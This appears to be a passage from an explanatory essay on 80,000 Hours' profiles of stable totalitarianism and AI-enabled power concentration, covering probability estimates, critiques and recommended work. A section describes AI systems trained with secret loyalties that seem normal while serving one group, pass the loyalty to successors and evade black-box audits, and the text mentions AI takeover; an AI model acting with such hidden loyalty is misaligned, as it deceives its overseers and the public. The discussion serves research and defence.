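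This could change the estimate substantially. Clare's 25% for the technology can stay the same. The chance that someone tries might be 90%, because dictators generally want to stay in power and a century would give many of them the opportunity. The chance of success might be 10%, twice Clare's figure, because the regime would not have to overpower anyone, though it would have to survive alongside foreign rivals indefinitely. Multiplying these gives 2.25%, or about 1 in 44, which is seven times Clare's result.

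These inputs are guesses, and the outcome would be less bad than global rule. If the regime controlled a fifth of humanity's future, the expected loss would be 2.25% × 20%, or 0.45% of humanity's future. Even if Clare's 0.3% referred entirely to regimes that controlled everything, the expected loss from the route he left out would be larger. Someone who counts only existential catastrophes in Ord's sense could ignore most of that loss, because the rest of humanity would keep its potential.

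Clare invites readers to use their own numbers. Because his estimate multiplies three inputs, modest disagreements about each can change the result a lot. The risk is about 1 in 8,600 if all three inputs are three times too high, and 8.4%, or about 1 in 12, if they are all three times too low.

Some researchers doubt that anyone should base policy on numbers like these. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that forecasters usually start from a group of similar past events, which they choose by intuition. Insurers can group car accidents well enough, but geopolitical events are much harder to group. For Clare's success step, a forecaster could look at past totalitarian regimes, none of which became permanent, or at wars in which one side had far better technology, many of which ended in conquest. The two groups would suggest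 very different probabilities.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers two measures, belief and plausibility, as an alternative to a single probability. Roughly, belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves it open. A single figure of 0.3% doesn't show the gap between the two for stable totalitarianism. Belief would be low because no regime has come close to achieving it, but plausibility could be much higher because little evidence rules it out.

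Publishing the numbers had the benefit Caplan claims, because readers could see which step they disagreed with and Clare could change it. But the estimate rose a hundredfold within months, so the new figure doesn't deserve much confidence either.

### Entry without exit

A small risk can become a large one if humanity faces it for long enough. If the chance of falling under an inescapable totalitarian regime were 1% each century, the chance of remaining free for *n* centuries would be 0.99ⁿ. After 100 centuries, that is about 37%, so the chance of having fallen would be about 63%, and it would approach certainty with enough time. Edson Reistad made a similar argument in *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, a post for the EA Forum's Draft Amnesty, a week in February 2026 when users shared unfinished drafts. If Clare's revised figure applied to every century, the chance of having fallen after 100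 centuries would be about 27%.

Clare's calculation doesn't imply that his estimate applies to every century, though. He is estimating what might happen as powerful AI arrives, and humanity may go through that transition only once. If the risk began at 1% and halved each century, the total for all time would be about 2%.

The argument also assumes that no regime ever falls. Suppose instead that each century an entrenched regime had a 10% chance of falling, and a free world still had a 1% chance of producing a new one. In the long run, humanity would spend 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, of its time under such regimes. That would be terrible, but it is a long way from inevitable, permanent oppression.

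Finally, totalitarianism has to be the only condition that humanity cannot leave. But extinction is also permanent, and free institutions might become permanent too, since the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* could preserve a democracy's goals as well as a dictator's. If extinction and permanent free institutions together had a 3% chance per century and totalitarianism had 1%, the chance of eventually ending in totalitarianism would be only about 25%.

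### What faster AI progress changes

Clare's 25% for the technology now looks low. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks when AI might automate the work of building better AI. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In its next update, the group shortened its timelines only slightly, but it had improved its model and evidence and felt somewhat more confident in the results.

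Clare's estimate covers a century, so even if these forecasts are wrong by several decades, AI would probably become capable enough within that period. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such AI would make entrenchment technically possible. The main remaining doubt is whether a dictator could make the AI reliably loyal, and forecasts of AI's capabilities don't settle that.

Raising the technology figure to 75% would triple Clare's result to about 0.9%, and raising it to 100% would quadruple it to 1.25%, or 1 in 80. The result could go higher only if someone were also more likely to try or more likely to succeed. Faster AI progress could raise or lower the chance of success. If AI improved very quickly, a lead of a few months might become decisive, and other countries would have less time to organise resistance. But if several rival countries reached the same level at about the same time, none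 of them would have a decisive advantage.

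## What the profile advises people to do, and what replaced it

Clare puts the risk at only about 0.3%, but he thinks some people should work on it. 80,000 Hours rated the problem "sometimes recommended". This meant that work on it could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but the staff knew of fewer good opportunities than for their top problems. In June 2025, the organisation replaced stable totalitarianism on its list with a broader problem, the use of AI to concentrate power, which it now ranks second.

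### Why only "sometimes"?

In 2024, 80,000 Hours listed stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge". Clare explains that such problems may be extremely pressing, but that their nature is unclear and their solutions are undeveloped. He also writes that the only reason stable totalitarianism might not be one of the most important problems is its low probability. The shortage of useful jobs probably affected the rating more, because 80,000 Hours had given Hilton's 2022 version the same rating even though its probability estimate was a hundred times lower.

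Clare considers the problem neglected because he knows of nobody who works only on it. He also raises the main objection, which is that almost every country would suffer from a permanent totalitarian superpower, so perhaps a large part of NATO countries' military spending (almost $1.2 trillion in 2023) should count as spending to prevent one. Counting even 0.1% of it would add $1.2 billion a year, at least 12 times the $10 million to $100 million he estimates for related work. That would lower the problem's neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale from between 6 and 8 to just under 4.

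Clare replies that hardly any of these institutions are thinking about the worst possibility, a technological breakthrough that brings back large-scale conquest and makes the result permanent. His reply is most convincing for a regime that entrenches itself at home, since NATO's armies exist to deter attacks on its members, not to free other countries' citizens. It is less convincing for conquest, because armies resist it even if their generals haven't considered its long-term effects.

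Few readers can influence the forces that have ended past regimes, and trying would be very risky, so Clare suggests work that could help before a regime becomes permanent. He thinks this work will suit people who rate the risk higher than he does or are unusually well placed to reduce it.

### Four kinds of work

Clare puts AI governance first because most routes to stable totalitarianism depend on advanced AI. He imagines international institutions that would monitor where people are developing advanced AI and what they plan to use it for. Remote shutdown technology could then stop dictators from using dangerous systems. But a dictator who already rules a great power can refuse to let inspectors in. Laws or technical limits on autonomous weapons might also prevent one person from commanding a large army. The employers he names include a technology centre at RAND, the Simon Institute, the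 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Other people could study the risks of global coordination. They might design international institutions that intrude as little as possible and protect human rights, or work out which dangers individual states could manage alone. Clare suggests doing this work at the Mercatus Center (where Caplan works), the think tank Chatham House, or multilateral organisations. He admits 80,000 Hours has not looked into this area deeply, and names no existing project that a reader could join.

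A third option is to build technology that helps people defend themselves more than it helps anyone attack them. The technologist Vitalik Buterin calls this "defensive accelerationism". Clare's examples are encryption, cybersecurity, tools for spotting manipulative content, and better protective equipment, which would make it harder to threaten a country with biological weapons. He names no employers and knows of little work beyond Buterin's essay. Many of these tools would also help a dictator. For example, good cybersecurity could protect a totalitarian state's AI projects from foreign attempts to disrupt them, including the remote shutdowns that Clare hopes for.

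Finally, people could defend democratic institutions. Fewer totalitarian states would mean less chance that one of them gains a decisive lead in AI, and a better chance that tolerance and free expression shape the long-term future. This option has the most jobs, at organisations such as V-Dem, Freedom House, the Carnegie Endowment and research centres at Stanford and Notre Dame. It is also the least specific to the problem. Clare says 80,000 Hours has not examined these programmes closely, so it is unclear from his list whether one more employee would make permanent tyranny less likely.

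### Could global monitoring create the danger?

Clare's ideas for AI governance create some of the risk of stable totalitarianism that he wants others to study. Inspectors would need access to every country's data centres to find secret AI projects, and the power to shut those projects down. A totalitarian group that captured the inspectors' institution would gain that access and power. Clare accepts that the world may have to take some of this risk to avoid other catastrophes. He wants researchers to minimise it, but says 80,000 Hours isn't sure how to make the trade-off.

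Caplan opposes political integration much more firmly. He estimates that merging all countries into one would raise the risk of a thousand-year tyranny from 0.1% to 25%, so a world government would have to reduce the risk of something equally bad by about 25 percentage points just to offset that.

However, an AI inspectorate need not be a world government. If every member stayed independent, Caplan's figure would remain at 0.1%. But the number of countries may be a poor measure of the risk from AI. An agency that could switch off everyone else's best systems while running its own might dominate the world even if every country kept its own government. It would be far less useful to a dictator if it could inspect data centres but had no advanced AI. Much of the dispute may therefore depend on which powers the agency has.

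Clare thinks it is a mistake to cite Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as an argument for a global surveillance state. On his reading, Bostrom claims only that if any new technology might destroy the world, preventing catastrophe may require "preventive policing and global governance". This defends Bostrom against the charge of advocating surveillance, but anyone who believes the condition is true still has a reason to want the policing. Clare's own proposal for monitoring AI depends on a narrower version of the condition, that AI is dangerous enough to need worldwide oversight.

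### How 80,000 Hours replaced the profile

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours published *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile by Cody Fenwick. He based it largely on Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. Fenwick describes three ways to seize power. The developers of an AI system could use it to take control, a military leader could stage a coup with AI-controlled weapons, or a politician could use AI surveillance and policing to crush the opposition. Clare's scenario of a democracy collapsing could have included all of these, but he said little about how they would happen.

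The list changed in June, and *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* gave two reasons for replacing stable totalitarianism. The staff wanted to focus on the scenarios they considered most likely to be severe and urgent, in which people use AI to concentrate power. They also worried that small groups could gain dangerous control without creating a traditional totalitarian state. The second reason explains more of the change, because Clare had already put AI at the centre of his article.

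Because so few people worked on power grabs, the staff thought it might be even more important for people to consider working on them than on AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. The staff also warned that power grabs might turn out to be a less pressing problem once more people had studied them.

The current profile is Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025). Hadshar works at Forethought and co-wrote the paper Fenwick used. Her article is now at the web address Fenwick's used to have, which is probably why a podcast listing gives April 2025 as the date she first published it and December as the date she updated it. In January 2026, Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduced the list, with extreme power concentration second, between power-seeking AI systems and engineered pandemics.

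Stable totalitarianism is not among the five emerging challenges that 80,000 Hours now lists, which include the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space. Hadshar still recommends Clare's article as further reading on how bad power concentration could be.

### Oligarchs instead of dictators

| | Clare's profile (2024) | Hadshar's profile (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes power | A totalitarian state, or someone who turns a democracy or world institution into one | A small group, such as AI company executives, government officials or military leaders |
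| How | Conquest, threats, or control of a powerful government, followed by entrenchment | Power grabs, enormous wealth, and damage to the public's ability to understand events |
| Result | The complete subservience of the population, for centuries or forever | A few people make all the important decisions, probably for a very long time |
| Probability | About 0.3% over a century | No overall figure |
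| Rating | Sometimes recommended | Highest priority |

Hadshar mainly argues that strikes and mutinies would lose their force if AI systems could do all the work. Anyone who wants to run a huge company or overthrow a government now needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Some coups have succeeded with few soldiers even without AI, because other forces did not intervene. Sixty soldiers were enough in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. AI could let a small group gain much more power, although seizing one government would not give the group control over the rest of the world.

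A group could also gain power by becoming rich. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to care about voters. At the extreme, one country or company might grow until it owned almost everything. Hadshar acknowledges that this would be hard. That country or company would have to start with more than half of the world's economic output, keep its technology from spreading and give up some of the benefits of trade. No country now produces more than a quarter of world output.

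Hadshar calls her third route "epistemic interference". AI progress might become too fast or secretive for most people to follow, and the AI advisers they relied on might favour the companies that built them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines an America that still holds elections, but whose parties use biased AI systems to choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best handouts wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Clare's definition of totalitarianism would not cover this country, because its citizens are comfortable and nobody needs to terrorise them.

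This broader definition makes the outcome more likely but not always as bad. Hadshar accepts that AI could make everyone rich, and that rulers who could never lose power would have no rational reason to torture dissidents, though they might still do it out of spite or fanaticism. She still thinks rule by a few would be unjust, would leave less room for different ways of life, and might make one group's moral mistakes permanent. The higher rating therefore does not mean 80,000 Hours now considers Clare's original outcome more likely.

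### Checking what AI systems are loyal to

The new advice is more technical. Hadshar recommends training AI systems to obey the law, sharing access to the best systems more widely, building data centres in several democracies, protecting whistleblowers, and developing AI tools that help people reason and coordinate. She also wants companies to disclose what their systems can do and how people are using them.

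Fenwick and Hadshar both call for checking AI systems for secret loyalties. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to work normally while serving the interests of one person or group. If a company's AI had such a loyalty and helped build the next version, it could pass the loyalty on. Governments and armies could eventually depend, without knowing it, on systems that obeyed the company's chief executive. Inspectors could test a system in many situations, examine its internal computations, or search its training data for signs of tampering. They might still fail if the company denied them access or had much better AI than they did.

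Researchers have already built simple examples of AI models with secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that people can train secret loyalties into openly available models without black-box audits, which examine only a system's inputs and outputs, detecting them. It describes the problem as tractable, partly because a secret loyalty has to serve a particular person or group, which gives defenders something to look for.

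Hadshar thinks such audits are harder to misuse than detailed research into how a takeover might happen. But a dictator would also want to know whether an AI system is secretly disloyal. Finnveden and colleagues expect an entrenched regime to rely on similar tools to make sure its AI successor obeys. Better audits could therefore help a dictatorship last as well as protect a democracy.

The dilemma over global monitoring also arises within a single country. Hadshar warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. Publicising the danger could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power or start a scramble for it. For these reasons, she advises most readers to bear the risk in mind but not work on it directly, despite the "highest priority" rating. She thinks working on it is probably the best option for the few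 who are well placed to help.

### Is it worse than AI takeover?

In *New 80k problem profile*, the Forum post announcing her profile, Hadshar describes several disagreements among researchers. Some see no meaningful difference between power concentration and AI takeover, since humanity loses control of its future either way. Some worry only about one ruler or a handful having unchecked power, while others worry about thousands of people having it. Researchers also disagree about whether deliberate power grabs matter more than economic forces, and about whether to fear company executives or heads of state. Because it is unclear which route matters most, Hadshar favours measures that would help against all of them, such as transparency about who is using which AI capabilities and how much computing power they have.

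A commenter from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder, thought the risk was at least as great as the risk of AI takeover and hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027. Another commenter objected that Hadshar had left out the best solution, a ban on superintelligent AI until someone knows how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that less capable AI might also concentrate power dangerously, so a ban might have to stop AI development quite soon.

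A third commenter was much more optimistic, arguing that people soon run out of selfish uses for wealth, so rulers with the resources of a galaxy would spend most of them on altruistic goals and could prevent the worst suffering using few of those resources. This may be true of greedy rulers, but it is not very reassuring about the fanatics who worry Althaus, because making their enemies suffer may be one of their goals.

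*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by a writer called nonplus, estimates the risk from each kind of ruler. It gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. This is more than 70 times Clare's figure, but it depends on those two assumptions and includes rulers who might be kind. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with an AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their own government could see the danger and stop them.

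In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) takes the threat from companies more seriously. She argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI rapidly accelerated AI research, although she notes that the top companies are now only months apart. The disagreement affects what people should do, because giving a government more control over AI companies would help in Cotra's scenario but could worsen some of the scenarios nonplus considers most likely.

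### A small field with more money

In late 2025, Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and of one public round of grants, worth $4 million. Funding opportunities have since grown. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, offered grants in twelve areas, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year, and money for people moving into the field. MATS, a research training programme, offers mentoring on secret loyalties. IAPS, one of the employers Clare had recommended, has published a report on defending AI systems against secret loyalties.

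The number of people working on AI risks is still small. In its current career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 work on alignment and control, and that the number working on many other AI risks is only "in the tens".

Most of this work concerns democracies. Longview Philanthropy plans to focus on how democratic governments use AI, because it thinks authoritarian governments would be much harder to influence. It would also fund research on building more computing power in democracies, which could help them stay ahead of autocracies. But that would do little for people already living under a regime that entrenches itself at home.
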